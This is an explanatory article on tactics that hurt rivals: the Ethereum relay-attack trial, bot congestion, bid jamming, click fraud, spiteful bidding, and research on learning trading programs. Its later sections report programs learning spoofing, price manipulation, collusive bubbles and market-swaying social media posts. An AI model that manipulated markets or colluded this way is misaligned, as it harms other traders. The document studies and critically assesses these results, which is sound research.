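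Clarke declared a mistrial on 7 November 2025 because the jury couldn't agree on a verdict after a three-week trial and three days of deliberation, according to Bloomberg Law's *MIT Grad Brothers Fraud Jury Unable to Reach a Verdict* (2025). DL News reported that jurors had told the court that some of them had cried and many hadn't slept. The prosecution and defense had disagreed over whether the brothers could be guilty if they didn't know their actions were illegal.

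On 16 November 2026 Clarke acquitted both brothers. She found that the false fields in the header "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient", because the relay never looked at them. She described Ethereum as a "trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use" (quoted in Toon, 2026, *Code is Law*). She compared the case to that of Avraham Eisenberg, who borrowed millions from the trading platform Mango Markets against almost worthless collateral. A judge had acquitted Eisenberg of fraud in 2025 on similar grounds, and prosecutors have appealed.

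By this reasoning, the lie would have mattered only if the relay had checked the fields, in which case the attack would have failed. The attack succeeded because the relay didn't check them. The false header did affect the result by making the network reject the competing block, but the computers that rejected it weren't deceived, since they correctly recognised the block as invalid.

Chowdhary reports that Clarke ordered the case closed, so there will be no second trial. But the decision doesn't make such attacks legal in general. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* quotes Clarke saying the question wasn't whether the brothers' conduct was moral "or even whether it violated uncharged crimes". Prosecutors could try a different charge, such as computer hacking, against the next person who does something similar.

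### When bots get in each other's way

Most congestion on blockchains probably has causes other than attempts to block a rival. On Ethereum, a user's transaction may miss a block just because the builder who included it lost the auction for that block. On faster and cheaper networks, bots create congestion by sending too many speculative transactions.

This is a particular problem on Solana, a separate blockchain with very low fees, and on Ethereum's secondary networks, which process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. Many of these networks don't have a public mempool, so a bot can't see which trades are coming. Instead it sends a transaction that checks whether there is a price difference to exploit, trades if there is, and otherwise stops. If an attempt costs one cent and a successful trade earns $10, the bot makes money on average when more than one in a thousand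 attempts succeeds, so it could send hundreds of failed transactions for each success and still profit.

The result can look like an attack because the network fills up with transactions that accomplish nothing, other users wait longer or pay more, and each bot's attempts slightly slow its rivals'. It resembles speculative triggering at Eurex before the exchange introduced discard addresses, when firms sent orders they mostly didn't want because an early place in the queue was valuable.

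The sender's incentives differ, though. A racing bot would do better on an empty network, because its transactions would get through sooner, whereas the Fomo3D winner needed the network to be full. A good test is therefore whether the sender would still have sent the transactions if nobody else had been competing. The Fomo3D winner had no other use for 8 million gas of meaningless instructions, while a bot looking for price differences would keep looking for them. The hammerbots of March 2020 remain ambiguous under this test, since somebody would have to establish what their transactions were meant to do.

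The test doesn't help the people stuck in the queue. A firm might also notice that its wasted attempts slow its rivals more than itself, and send more of them than it needs. Every transaction would still be a real attempt to trade, so an outsider could hardly prove that some had a second purpose.

### Selling the head start

One way to discourage these races is to sell the advantage the bots are racing for. Arbitrum, one of Ethereum's largest secondary networks, has done this since April 2025 with a system called Timeboost. Arbitrum previously processed transactions in order of arrival, which rewarded bots for fast connections and for sending many attempts.

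Under Timeboost, bots bid to use an express lane for one minute. The bids are secret, and the winner pays the second-highest bid. During that minute, the winner's transactions go straight through while everyone else's wait an extra 200 milliseconds. The winner can't see other people's waiting transactions or change their order.

A bot with the express lane can react up to 200 milliseconds later than a rival and still get its transaction in first. That makes it pointless for the rival to spend heavily to save a few milliseconds. Money that would have gone into faster connections goes to Arbitrum instead.

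The winner is also paying to delay its rivals. The express lane doesn't make anyone's transactions faster than they were before Timeboost, so the whole advantage comes from the 200 milliseconds everyone else has to wait. This is far milder than block stuffing, because the delay is short and known in advance, and any rival can bid for the lane. But a bidder may pay partly to keep a particular competitor out. If the lane would bring a firm $50 in extra profit, and losing it to its main rival would cost the firm another $30, it should bid up to $80.

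An express lane also gives bots little reason to stop guessing. The winner still doesn't know where the next price difference will appear, and failed attempts cost as little as before. Bots without the lane may still find opportunities the winner missed. Charging more for failed transactions would address the spam more directly, but it would also penalise ordinary users whose trades fail because the price has moved.

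Selling priority wouldn't have prevented the Fomo3D attack either, because Ethereum already sold priority through its fees, and the winner bought nearly all of it for a few minutes.

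## Draining a rival's budget in advertising auctions

The winner of the Fomo3D game paid for the block space that kept rivals out, but in search advertising a bidder can make a rival pay for its own removal. Advertisers usually set a daily spending limit, and once they reach it, their ads disappear from the results until the next day. A competitor who makes them reach it sooner has less competition for the rest of the day. The competitor can do this by raising the price of the rival's clicks, which requires only a bid, or by click fraud, which here means clicking on the rival's ads to use up its budget.

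### How search engines sell clicks

An advertiser tells a search engine which search terms it wants to appear next to and the most it will pay for a click. When someone searches for one of those terms, the search engine holds an auction for the advertising places on the page. In the simplest version, the highest bid gets the top place, the second-highest gets the next one, and so on. An advertiser pays only when someone clicks its ad, and the price is just above the next-highest bid. Economists call this a generalised second-price auction.

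Overture, an early seller of search advertising, originally charged advertisers what they bid, so advertisers kept trying to lower their bids. *Strategic Bidder Behavior in Sponsored Search Auctions* gives the example of an advertiser who pays $0.80 for the top place while the next bid is $0.60. A bidding program would cut the $0.80 bid to $0.61. When several advertisers used such programs, prices rose gradually and then dropped suddenly, over and over.

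Under the second-price rule, the advertiser can leave its bid at $0.80 and pay about $0.61. But its price then depends on the next-highest bid, and whoever made that bid can raise it without paying more.

Google also considers how likely people are to click on an advertisement and how relevant it is, so a lower bid can win a higher place. The calculations below leave this out.

### Bid jamming

Bid jamming means bidding just below a rival so that the rival pays as much as possible per click. Suppose a rival bids $5.00 per click and has a daily budget of $100. A smaller firm bids $2.00 and takes second place, and a third advertiser bids $0.50. The rival pays $2.01 per click, so its budget buys about 50 clicks. If the smaller firm raises its bid to $4.99, it stays in second place and still pays $0.51, but the rival's price rises to $5.00 and its budget buys only 20 clicks.

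To work out what the smaller firm gains, suppose people search for ten hours a day, the top place brings five clicks an hour and the second place brings three, and each click is worth $3.00 to the firm.

| | Firm bids $2.00 | Firm bids $4.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's price per click | $2.01 | $5.00 |
| Hours until the rival's budget runs out | About 10 | 4 |
| Firm's clicks in second place | 30 | 12 |
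| Firm's clicks in top place | 0 | 30 |
| Firm's profit for the day | About $75 | About $105 |

The firm makes about $30 more and spends nothing on harming the rival. The search engine gets the rival's $100 either way.

Jamming backfires if the rival lowers its bid to $4.98. The firm then has the top place and pays $4.99 for clicks worth $3.00, and 15 clicks would wipe out the day's gain. The rival, now in second place, would pay only $0.51 per click. It could get 30 clicks a day for about $15, more clicks than its whole $100 budget was buying in the top place. Jamming is therefore a good tactic only against a rival that isn't paying attention or insists on being first.

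A safer bid for the firm would be $3.00. That would still raise the rival's price to $3.01 and cut its clicks to about 33, and the firm would never pay more for a click than it was worth. But an advertiser with no wish to harm anyone might make the same bid, so an outsider couldn't tell the two apart.

Zhou and Lukose (2006), in *Vindictive Bidding in Keyword Auctions*, worked out how a fight like this ends if both sides keep reacting and neither runs out of money. In their example, a click is worth $1.00 to the leader and $0.50 to the runner-up, the second place gets half as many clicks as the top place, and the third bid is $0.10. The leader starts by bidding $1.00 and paying $0.50. The runner-up raises its bid to $0.99, so the leader drops to $0.98, leaving the runner-up in the top place and paying $0.98 for clicks worth $0.50 to it. They keep undercutting each other by a cent until the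 leader bids $0.56 and the runner-up bids $0.55. The leader then prefers to stay on top, paying only five cents more per click than at the start.

### Evidence that advertisers did it

Zhou and Lukose looked for jamming in Overture's bids, which were public at the time. They collected the top seven bids for 55 search terms related to "inkjet", a competitive market where the second price averaged $1.67. About 40% of neighbouring bids were equal or differed by one cent. They argued that such small gaps should be uncommon if advertisers weren't trying to hurt each other.

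This is suggestive, but there are other explanations. An advertiser who wants to rank above a competitor can look up the competitor's bid and add a cent. Some advertisers may have kept habits or software from when they paid their own bids and a one-cent gap saved them money. Two advertisers can also pick the same round number. Zhou and Lukose had no record of how bids changed over time, so they couldn't tell whether the lower bidder had raised its bid towards the higher bid or the higher bidder had set its bid just above the lower one.

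Better evidence is that GoToast sold bidding software with a rule named "Gap Jammer". Presumably some advertisers wanted to jam their rivals, although the rule's existence doesn't show how many used it or whether they made money from it.

Jamming is probably harder now, because the attacker has to guess where the rival's bid is. In slides for its antitrust case against Google, the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) complained that the company doesn't tell advertisers how it calculates its ranking score. Search Engine Land's *What is RGSP?* reports that Google has also used a randomised version of the auction. If chance can reverse the order of two close bids, a jammer will sometimes win clicks it doesn't want.

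### Paying to hurt a rival

Zhou and Lukose assumed that advertisers hurt a rival only when doing so costs them nothing. Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003), in *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, studied bidders who will give up some of their own profit to hurt a rival. In their model, the winner's payoff is its own profit, while a loser's payoff falls by α times the winner's profit, where α measures how spiteful the loser is.

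In an ordinary second-price auction for one item, a bidder does best by bidding exactly what the item is worth to it. A spiteful bidder should bid more, because a higher bid can raise the price the rival pays when the rival wins. Bidding slightly above the item's value costs very little, since the increase rarely changes who wins, and when it does, the bidder overpays by only a tiny amount.

Suppose each bidder's value *v* is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1. If all bidders are equally spiteful, then in equilibrium (when nobody can do better by changing strategy alone) each bids

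((1 + α) × *v* + α) / (1 + 2α)

With α = 0, the bid equals *v*. With α = 1, a bidder who values the item at 40 cents bids 60 cents, and one who values it at 90 cents bids about 93. The second bidder overbids less because it is less likely to lose, and so its bid is less likely to set the rival's price.

Morgan and colleagues also consider a spiteful bidder with α = 1 facing one honest rival. The spiteful bidder's best bid is halfway between the item's value and $1. Their formulas imply that its average profit falls from 16.7 cents to 12.5, while the rival's falls from 16.7 cents to 4.2. The seller gains most of what the two bidders lose, and its average revenue rises from 33.3 cents to 45.8. If both bidders are spiteful, each makes 5.6 cents on average.

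In *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham similarly found that if bidders are even slightly spiteful but still care about their own profit, sellers earn more on average from second-price auctions than from auctions where winners pay their own bids. They also found that revealing what the item is worth to each bidder reduces the seller's revenue in second-price auctions.

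Some people seem to be spiteful even when they gain nothing from it. Live Science's *The Science of Spite Explained* describes a laboratory auction in which bidders saw the highest bid and could then bid again. A losing bidder who raised their bid but kept it below the highest could only make the winner pay more. Behaviour tended to be all or nothing, and 70% of participants were consistent in how kind or spiteful they were.

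A firm that cares only about money can have the same incentive, because a rival's loss today may become the firm's profit later. In the jamming example, the rival overpaid by about $60 for its 20 clicks and the smaller firm gained about $30. Each dollar the rival overpaid was worth about 50 cents to the firm, so the firm should behave roughly like a spiteful bidder with α = 0.5. The comparison is inexact because the theory covers a single sale of one item, without budgets.

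### Microsoft v. Lam

Click fraud uses up the budget faster than jamming does, and the rival gets no customers for its money. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) explains that the attacker's own advertisements then face less competition and the price it pays may fall. An attacker can also load a rival's advertisements repeatedly without clicking. This makes them look unpopular, so the search engine gives them worse positions or charges more for good ones.

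In June 2009 Microsoft sued Eric Lam, Gordon Lam and Melanie Suen of Vancouver over clicks on its advertising platform, adCenter. According to the complaint, quoted in Bowman (2009), car insurance advertisers began complaining of suspicious activity on 24 March 2008. Searches for a few exact phrases, such as "auto insurance quote", had suddenly increased, and each wave led to clicks on the top advertisements. Microsoft compared this to a hundred people in a room typing the same three words at once. It found similar spikes in searches related to the online game World of Warcraft.

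Microsoft alleged that Eric Lam ran or worked for low-ranked websites that collected the details of people looking for insurance and sold those details to insurers. Fake clicks on competitors' advertisements allegedly used up their budgets, which moved Lam's advertisements up the page and brought in more visitors. The clicks came through hundreds of thousands of internet addresses, according to RTTNews' *Microsoft sues three people for 'click fraud'*. NZ Herald reported that Microsoft's engineers spent a year blocking or limiting this traffic in what the company called a game of cat and mouse.

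Microsoft's most persuasive evidence was how selective the clicks were. During some of the worst periods, the addresses used for the fraud produced thousands of clicks on competitors' advertisements but only a few on those of the defendants' companies, which Microsoft thought were probably tests. Microsoft also said it had traced the fraudulent clicks to computers that Lam had registered or operated. Lam did business in both insurance leads and World of Warcraft, two markets with little else in common. A legal commentary from York University pointed out that few culprits would be this easy to identify.

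According to the complaint, Lam had himself reported click fraud to Microsoft and received a small credit, which at first diverted suspicion from him. Microsoft credited nearly $1.5 million to affected advertisers and sought at least $750,000 in damages.

In May 2010, Microsoft (2010) announced a confidential settlement with Lam and said the lawsuit had ended the click fraud described in the complaint. The allegations are detailed and consistent with one another, but no court ruled on them.

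It is hard to say how common such attacks were. The auditing firm Click Forensics put click fraud at 13.8% in the first quarter of 2009, according to SC Magazine's *Microsoft seeks 750000 in lawsuit over click fraud*, but most advertising companies disputed estimates this high. Website owners also commit click fraud by clicking on ads on their own pages to earn money, and this may well have been more common than attacks on competitors.

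Microsoft said in 2010 that it monitored traffic to avoid charging advertisers for invalid clicks. But it had just discovered what it called click laundering, in which malicious software led ordinary people to websites where they unknowingly clicked on advertisements. These clicks are hard to filter out because they come from real people's computers. If a platform recognises a fake click immediately, the advertiser's budget is safe, but a refund weeks later doesn't make up for the hours when the advertiser was missing from the page.

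### Fake clicks and real bids

Microsoft's ten legal claims included breach of contract, which was fairly straightforward because adCenter's terms explicitly forbade this kind of clicking. An attacker who doesn't advertise on the platform may never have accepted its terms, so Microsoft also argued that click fraud unlawfully interferes with the contracts between a platform and its advertisers. According to York University's commentary, this claim could matter more in future cases, but the case settled before the court ruled on it.

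Bid jamming was "perfectly legal" in the search auctions of 2006, according to Zhou and Lukose. A jammer makes a real bid, and although it can lower that bid later, it must pay for every click it gets before then. Coscia's spoofing, by contrast, depended on cancelling large orders before anyone could trade with them.

The motives of jammers and spoofers are more alike, since both hope that nobody will accept their offers. A ban on jamming would have to rely on motive, because an advertiser can pay the same for second place whether it bids $2.00 or $4.99, and many honest advertisers will bid somewhere in between.

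### Programs that spread a budget over the day

Many advertisers now give a budget and a goal to a program that bids for them. *Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (2026) reports that this arrangement increasingly dominates online advertising. These programs usually try to make the budget last, which changes what a jammer can achieve.

One method is pacing, in which the program lowers all its bids by the same proportion. *Multiplicative Pacing Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2017) gives an example of a bidder with $10 who can win only the first six auctions if it bids the full value of each, but can win more if it bids $2. Another method is throttling, in which the program keeps its bids high but skips some auctions at random. *Throttling Equilibria in Auction Markets* (2021) says that Facebook, Google and LinkedIn have used throttling. Platforms also benefit when budgets last, because they earn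 less from later auctions if some bidders have already run out of money.

Pacing is the better defence against jamming. If the rival in the earlier example uses pacing, its program lowers its bid because $5.00 clicks are using up the budget too fast. The jammer, still bidding $4.99, then gets the top place and loses money on every click.

With throttling, the rival would still bid $5.00 but enter only 40% of the auctions, because its budget buys 20 of the 50 available clicks. The jammer would get the top place at $0.51 in the other 60%. Over the day, the jammer would receive the same 42 clicks and make the same $30 of extra profit, even though the rival's budget would last all day.

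Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, proved that a simple form of pacing holds up well even against an opponent who knows exactly how it works. The program multiplies its value for each item by a number λ and bids the result. After each auction it updates λ:

new λ = old λ + η × (budget per auction − amount just paid)

where η is a small number that sets how fast the program reacts. Suppose the budget is 20 cents per auction, η is 0.1 and λ is 0.80. If the program pays 60 cents for an item, λ falls to 0.76. If it then pays nothing in the next auction, λ rises to 0.78.

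A program that starts with λ at or below 0.20 can't run out of money early, whatever its rivals do. Items are worth at most $1, so when λ is 0.20 or lower, the program can't bid more than 20 cents. It therefore can't pay more than its budget per auction, so λ can't fall. By the update rule, the program can overspend in total only if λ ends up lower than it started, which is impossible if it started at or below 0.20.

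A strategic rival can still hurt the program by bidding higher in auctions it expects to lose. The program then pays more, which lowers λ and makes the rival's own wins cheaper. Fikioris and colleagues proved a limit on how much more a rival can earn through any such tactics than it would if the program always had time to adjust fully to the rival's bidding. This limit grows with the number of auctions to the power of two-thirds, so a thousand times as many auctions raises it only about a hundredfold. The rival may be able to gain considerably more when some items are worth almost nothing to the program.

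*Robust Temporal Guarantees in Budgeted Sequential Auctions* (2026) gives a similar guarantee when all the other bidders pool their money against one pacing program. If the two sides have equal budgets, the group can win at most 5,300 of 10,000 auctions.

### Would a program learn to drain a rival?

No published experiment appears to show a bidding program learning on its own to profit by exhausting a rival's budget. *Auctions Between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (2021) reports a related experiment in which two learning programs competed in repeated second-price auctions for an item worth 1 to one of them and 0.5 to the other. The program with the higher value almost always won and paid about 0.27 on average, though it would have paid 0.5 if its rival had bid its true value. The losing program thus lowered its rival's price instead of raising it, probably because every losing bid earned the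 same profit of zero, so it did not learn to favour higher bids.

*Learning to Bid in Non-Stationary Repeated First-Price Auctions* (2025) tested learning programs against 20 simulated bidders that paced their budgets. The programs did especially well when those bidders together couldn't afford every advertising slot. But in these auctions winners paid their own bids, so a program couldn't raise a rival's price by bidding just below the rival. The programs were more likely benefiting from rivals' tight budgets than causing them.

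In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), programs based on language models learned to bid low together, which saved them both money. The researchers had told them to seek this outcome and, if an opponent took advantage, to punish it by bidding high in the next round, so the experiment doesn't show what the programs would have done without these instructions.

Jamming is hard for a bidding program to learn because the reward comes late. The smaller firm in the example earns nothing extra for the first four hours, and a program that evaluates each auction separately would never link its afternoon profit to its morning bids. A program rewarded for the whole day's profit could learn to jam, especially if it were trained against rivals that kept bidding until their money ran out.

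An experiment could test this by training the same program against rivals with limited and unlimited budgets. If its losing bids went up only when the rivals could run out of money, it would have learned to drain them. The program should also learn jamming more easily against rivals that throttle than against rivals that pace, since a pacing rival lowers its bids and the jammer would soon win expensive clicks.

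## Trading programs that learned to manipulate prices

Researchers have tested learning programs more thoroughly in simulated stock markets than in advertising auctions. In these simulations, programs have learned to place misleading orders, push prices up and down, and inflate bubbles together. In some experiments, the researchers supplied the tactic or a reward that led towards it. Those experiments are much weaker evidence that a real trading program would learn manipulation by accident.

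### What a learning trader observes, does and is rewarded for

The designer of a reinforcement-learning trader chooses what the program can observe, which actions it can take and how to calculate its reward. The program might observe its own holdings and the order book, and choose between buying, selling and waiting. The reward is usually the change in the total value of its cash and shares.

A simple method called Q-learning keeps a table with an entry for each combination of situation and action. The entry estimates how much profit will eventually follow from that action. As Goldstein explains, the program blends each new experience with what is already in the table. It mostly takes the action with the highest entry, but sometimes tries others. The update rule is

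new entry = (1 − *a*) × old entry + *a* × (reward + *g* × best entry in the next situation)

where *a* is the weight given to the new experience, and *g*, a number just below 1, makes later profits count for slightly less.

The last term allows a program to learn spoofing. Suppose the program has a share to sell, and the entry for an ordinary sell order is 60 cents. A large buy order earns nothing itself, but it leads to a situation where a sell order is worth 80 cents. If *g* is 0.95, the entry for the large buy order gradually rises towards 76 cents. The program then places the buy order first and sells afterwards, although nothing in the table represents deception.

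A table would be far too big for an order book with thousands of possible states, so most recent programs use neural networks to estimate the entries.

The reward can also include the value of assets the program holds elsewhere. In *The Coming Failure of Manipulation Law?*, Barr, Rauterberg, Shearer and Wellman consider an agent with assets tied to a benchmark, a published price that other contracts refer to. Suppose those assets gain $1,000 for each cent the benchmark rises, and the agent can raise it by 2 cents with purchases that lose $500. A program rewarded for total wealth would learn to make those purchases, since they leave it $1,500 better off.

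A program that researchers call a manipulator may not have learned to manipulate anything. In *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) gave one program that name because its reward included a bonus for trading a lot. They trained it on hourly cryptocurrency prices with no other traders present, and its trades had no effect on the price.

### Spoofing as a ready-made option

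An early study also left little for the program to discover. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) models a trader building a portfolio of two futures contracts while prices are rising. The model is a small grid in which each square represents a set of holdings, and the trader moves by buying or selling a contract. One square is blocked because too few people are willing to trade. The trader can go around it or choose an action labelled "spoofing", which moves the obstacle out of the way.

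The program calculated the best action for each square from complete knowledge of the grid's rules, rather than by experimenting in a market. When spoofing and honest trading had the same cost, spoofing was among the best actions on most squares. From the square next to the obstacle, a trader could reach the target in two moves by spoofing but needed four by trading honestly.

Martínez-Miranda and colleagues then raised the cost of each spoofing action from 1 to 4.53, to represent a fine, and honest trading became the best choice everywhere. This is just above the break-even point, where the cost of spoofing equals the value of the time it saves. If the trader receives a reward of 1 for every move it spends at the target, and each move of delay reduces the value of later rewards by 5%, getting there two moves sooner justifies a spoofing cost of up to about 4.52. But the trader in this model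 is fined every time it spoofs. If regulators caught one spoof in ten, the fine would have to be about ten times as large.

Making spoofing unreliable was less effective. Even when spoofing moved the obstacle only one time in ten, it remained among the best actions on several squares. The study is useful for thinking about incentives, but it can't show whether a program would discover spoofing without being given it as an option.

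### Spoofing assembled from ordinary orders

Later work suggests that a trading program can learn to spoof. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, refers to a 2022 simulation experiment, *Learning Not to Spoof*, in which a program trained only to maximise profit discovered that spoofing was its best strategy when other traders were watching the order book. Byrd also trained a separate program to recognise spoofing and used it to adjust the trader's rewards and actions. The trader then avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing.

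Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas (2024), in *Spoofing and Manipulating Order Books with Learning Algorithms*, worked out when a trading program can be expected to learn to manipulate prices. Their program is a market maker that, at each step, can place a small order to buy or sell, place a large order and cancel it before the next step, trade immediately at a worse price, or do nothing. They define manipulation as a sequence of these actions rather than any single one. A program that wants to sell is manipulating if it places a large buy order and then a sell order, and a program that wants to buy is manipulating if it does the reverse.

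They call the book buy-heavy if buyers at the best price want more than twice as many shares as sellers are offering there, and sell-heavy in the opposite case. They proved that a program can learn to manipulate if two conditions hold:

- In a buy-heavy book, an offer to sell is more likely to trade than a bid to buy.
- In a sell-heavy book, a bid to buy is more likely to trade than an offer to sell.

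The proof applies to any learning method that reliably finds the best strategy, but manipulation is the best strategy only at intermediate levels of aversion to holding shares. A program with a strong aversion sells immediately at the worse price, while one with a weak aversion will buy more. Manipulation also stops being worthwhile if the gap between buying and selling prices shrinks to zero, because selling immediately then costs nothing extra.

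Both conditions held for Apple, Amazon and Intel shares on Nasdaq in April 2023, whether a step lasted half a second, one second or five. For Apple, an offer to sell had a 10.5% chance of trading within a second when the order book was sell-heavy and a 19.1% chance when it was buy-heavy.

Those figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. Suppose a program has one Apple share to sell in a sell-heavy book. If it offers the share for three seconds in a row and the book doesn't change, it has a 28% chance of selling. If it instead uses the first second to place a large decoy buy order that makes the book buy-heavy, it has a 35% chance of selling in the next two seconds. With only two seconds in total, the decoy would slightly reduce its chances, so the tactic depends on the book staying buy-heavy for a while.

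The model probably makes spoofing look too safe, because the program buys only one share when someone trades against its large order. A real spoofer might have to buy thousands. Michael Coscia's program had elaborate rules for cancelling its large orders, but some of those orders still traded.

Cartea and colleagues also put two learning market makers in the same market. The programs' large orders rarely cancelled each other out, as they could have if one program had made the book look buy-heavy while the other made it look sell-heavy. When the programs kept learning as they traded, each learned to exploit the other's decoys. In one setting with half-second steps and equal starting inventories, one program averaged about 15 manipulative sequences in 50 steps and the other only about one. Both programs gained at the expense of the traders who reacted to the book, so this was closer to collusion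 than to one program degrading the other.

The Nasdaq data show that the market has the right conditions for a program to learn to manipulate prices, but not that any program trading there has done so.

### Buying slowly and selling at once

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, July 2026) tested whether a program could learn to profit from moving the price with real trades. The paper compared the program with a conventional method that was given the equations of the simulated market but had to estimate their parameters.

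The manipulation works because a trade ten times as large usually moves the price by much less than ten times as much. Suppose each purchase of one share raises the price by 1 cent. A trader buys ten shares one at a time, paying $10.00 for the first and $10.09 for the last, or $100.45 in total. The price is now $10.10. The trader then sells all ten at once, accepting 3 cents a share less than that for an immediate sale, and receives $100.70. The trader makes 25 cents without knowing anything about the company.

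In the simulated market, trading an amount *v* has two effects:

permanent change in price = 0.0001 × *v*^0.1

extra cost per unit for trading immediately = 0.0003 × *v*

A trade ten times as large therefore moves the price only 1.26 times as much. The price also fluctuates randomly at each step. The trader has 21 steps, can buy or sell up to 15 units in each, and must finish with no holdings, so it can't profit by betting on where the price will go.

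The program received only the price, the step number and its own holdings as input. One neural network set how much to trade, and another estimated the resulting profit. After 500 practice rounds, the program bought during the first 20 steps and sold everything in the final step.

The conventional method used data from simulated purchases spread evenly over time to estimate how trades affect the price, then calculated the best strategy. Tsaknaki and colleagues also calculated two benchmark strategies for a trader who knows the market perfectly. One uses a single buying speed and a single selling speed, while the other can trade a different amount at every step. The table gives the average profit per round, in ten-thousandths of a price unit, at three levels of random fluctuation.

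| Strategy | High (0.0168) | Medium (0.003) | Low (0.002) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge, two speeds | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Perfect knowledge, any speeds | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Estimated from 500 purchases | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Estimated from 5,000 purchases | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Learning program, 500 rounds | 11 | 5 | 5 |

At the high level, none of the profits was distinguishable from luck. At the medium level, only the learning program's profit was statistically significant by the usual 5% standard. The program made less on average than either perfect-knowledge strategy, but its results varied much less. The conventional method with 5,000 purchases produced a significant result in 5 of its 100 repetitions, as chance alone would. At the low level, this method did better than the learning program because it could estimate the market's behaviour accurately.

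These results support the claim that a program can find a profitable manipulation from little data, but the word "discover" slightly overstates what the program did. As printed, the reward formula adds the value of whatever the program buys and subtracts the value of whatever it sells. Tsaknaki and colleagues point out that this always makes buying the best immediate action. When they reversed the sign, the program sold first. The rules also forced it to close its position in the last step. The reward formula and the rules therefore largely determined that the program would buy and then sell, and it mainly learned how much to trade.

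The program seems to have learned that well. By the paper's formula, a trader who buys equal amounts for 20 steps and then sells everything in the last step can average at most about 0.0005, which is what the program made. Buying for 18 steps and selling over the last three could make about twice as much.

The comparison with the conventional method is also slightly uneven. Tsaknaki and colleagues repeated the estimation 100 times with new data, but they report only one set of test results for the learning program at each level of fluctuation. Four training runs followed a similar course, which is reassuring, but it isn't clear how often training would produce results this good.

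The high level of fluctuation in the table, though based on real data, is unrealistically high. Tsaknaki and colleagues calculated it from the volatility of Microsoft shares over 0.39 days, the time they assume a large order takes to complete, but then applied that much random movement at each of the 21 steps. Spread over the whole period, it would come to about 0.0037 per step, which is close to the medium level, where the learning program did best. The table therefore doesn't show that the tactic fails in realistic conditions.

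A more serious limitation is that the market has no other traders who could notice the steady buying or trade against it. A fixed formula sets the price, which never drifts back after a purchase. Tsaknaki and colleagues suggest testing markets where a trade's effect on the price fades, and markets with an order book and several strategic traders. Fading would probably make this tactic less profitable, because the first purchases would have lost some of their effect by the time the program sold.

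### Speculators that inflate a bubble together

Other traders can also make manipulation easier, especially if they buy because the price is rising. Tsaknaki and colleagues mention a 2020 experiment by Takanobu Mizuta that used a genetic algorithm, which improves strategies by mutation and selection. The algorithm learned to inflate the price in a market with trend-following traders and then sell to them.

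*Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026) examines what happens when several learning programs can manipulate prices at the same time. The simulated market has a few well-informed speculators, investors who follow trends, and arbitrageurs who trade against wrong prices but lack the money to correct them fully.

A made-up example shows how the speculators can profit. Suppose a share is worth $10 and every 200 shares bought or sold moves the price by $1:

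1. Two speculators each buy 100 shares. The price rises from $10 to $11, and they pay $10.50 on average.
2. Trend followers notice the rise and buy 200 shares, taking the price to $12. They pay $11.50 on average.
3. The speculators sell their 200 shares. The price falls to $11, and they receive $11.50 on average.
4. The trend followers notice the fall and sell their 200 shares for $10.50 on average. The price is back at $10.

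Each speculator makes $100 and the trend followers lose $200. The same plan works in reverse, with the speculators pushing the price too low first.

*Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) credits earlier work by De Long, Shleifer, Summers and Waldmann with showing that rational speculators may amplify the effect of trend followers. The paper derives a similar result for learning programs that trade in a market where a formula sets the price.

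Dou's result is more surprising because the speculators have to cooperate, even though each has a good reason to cheat. In the example, a speculator who sells first at $12 gets an average of $11.75 a share and makes $125, while the other gets an average of $11.25 and makes $75. Each therefore wants to sell just before the other, and if both expect this, they may never create the bubble. Cooperation is also difficult, according to Dou, because a speculator who abandons the plan is hard to punish if no large bubble appears.

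Ordinary collusion is simpler because the programs only have to keep competing less aggressively. According to Goldstein, programs in the earlier simulations by Dou and colleagues did this in two ways. When random trading had little effect on prices, they used price triggers, changing their behaviour if the price moved past a certain point. When random trading had a large effect, they earned similar profits because they ruled out some actions too readily as they learned, a flaw Goldstein calls "artificial stupidity".

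For the bubble experiments, the researchers gave the speculators planning modules, which estimate how an action now will affect later opportunities. They neither told the programs to create bubbles nor let them communicate. When trend following was strong, the programs still learned to buy together, let the trend followers push the price higher and then sell together. They coordinated through a more elaborate set of price triggers. Every speculator can see the price, so they can all use it as a signal for when to buy and when to sell.

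This is stronger evidence of discovery than the experiment with steady buying, because the programs had to find a multi-step plan that works only if others follow it too. The finding depends on there being only a few speculators and on trend followers trading aggressively enough. A useful follow-up would repeat the experiment with trend followers that also learn. If the trend followers bought less after each burst bubble, the speculators' profits would shrink, and their programs might never learn the plan or might abandon it.

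### Posts that sway another program

Byrd's 2025 experiment gave a trading program a second way to influence others, by posting on a simulated social media feed that another trading program was reading. The simulator replayed real Nasdaq orders for nine securities on five days, and both programs could add their own orders.

About every 30 seconds, the learning trader observed its holdings, its open orders and recent snapshots of the order book, then produced two numbers. The first determined how many shares to buy or sell. The second, from −1 to 1, set the tone of a post written by a small language model. The reward was the percentage change in the trader's portfolio value. Byrd didn't tell the trader what the second number meant or that anyone would read the posts.

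The other program traded about once a minute and couldn't learn from its mistakes. It used a separate language model to classify a sample of recent posts as positive, negative or neutral, and traded in the direction of the prevailing mood.

Byrd ran 180 trials in which the learning trader couldn't post and 180 in which it could. Its average profit was 50% higher when it could post, at $803 a day compared with about $533, and it made more in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concludes that the trader learned to influence the other program's trades for its own benefit.

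That may be right, but the averages don't establish it. The supposedly manipulated program lost about $17 a day without the posts and $20 with them. An extra loss of less than $3 can't explain an extra gain of $270. The rest must have come from trading against the replayed orders, whose senders couldn't react, or from chance.

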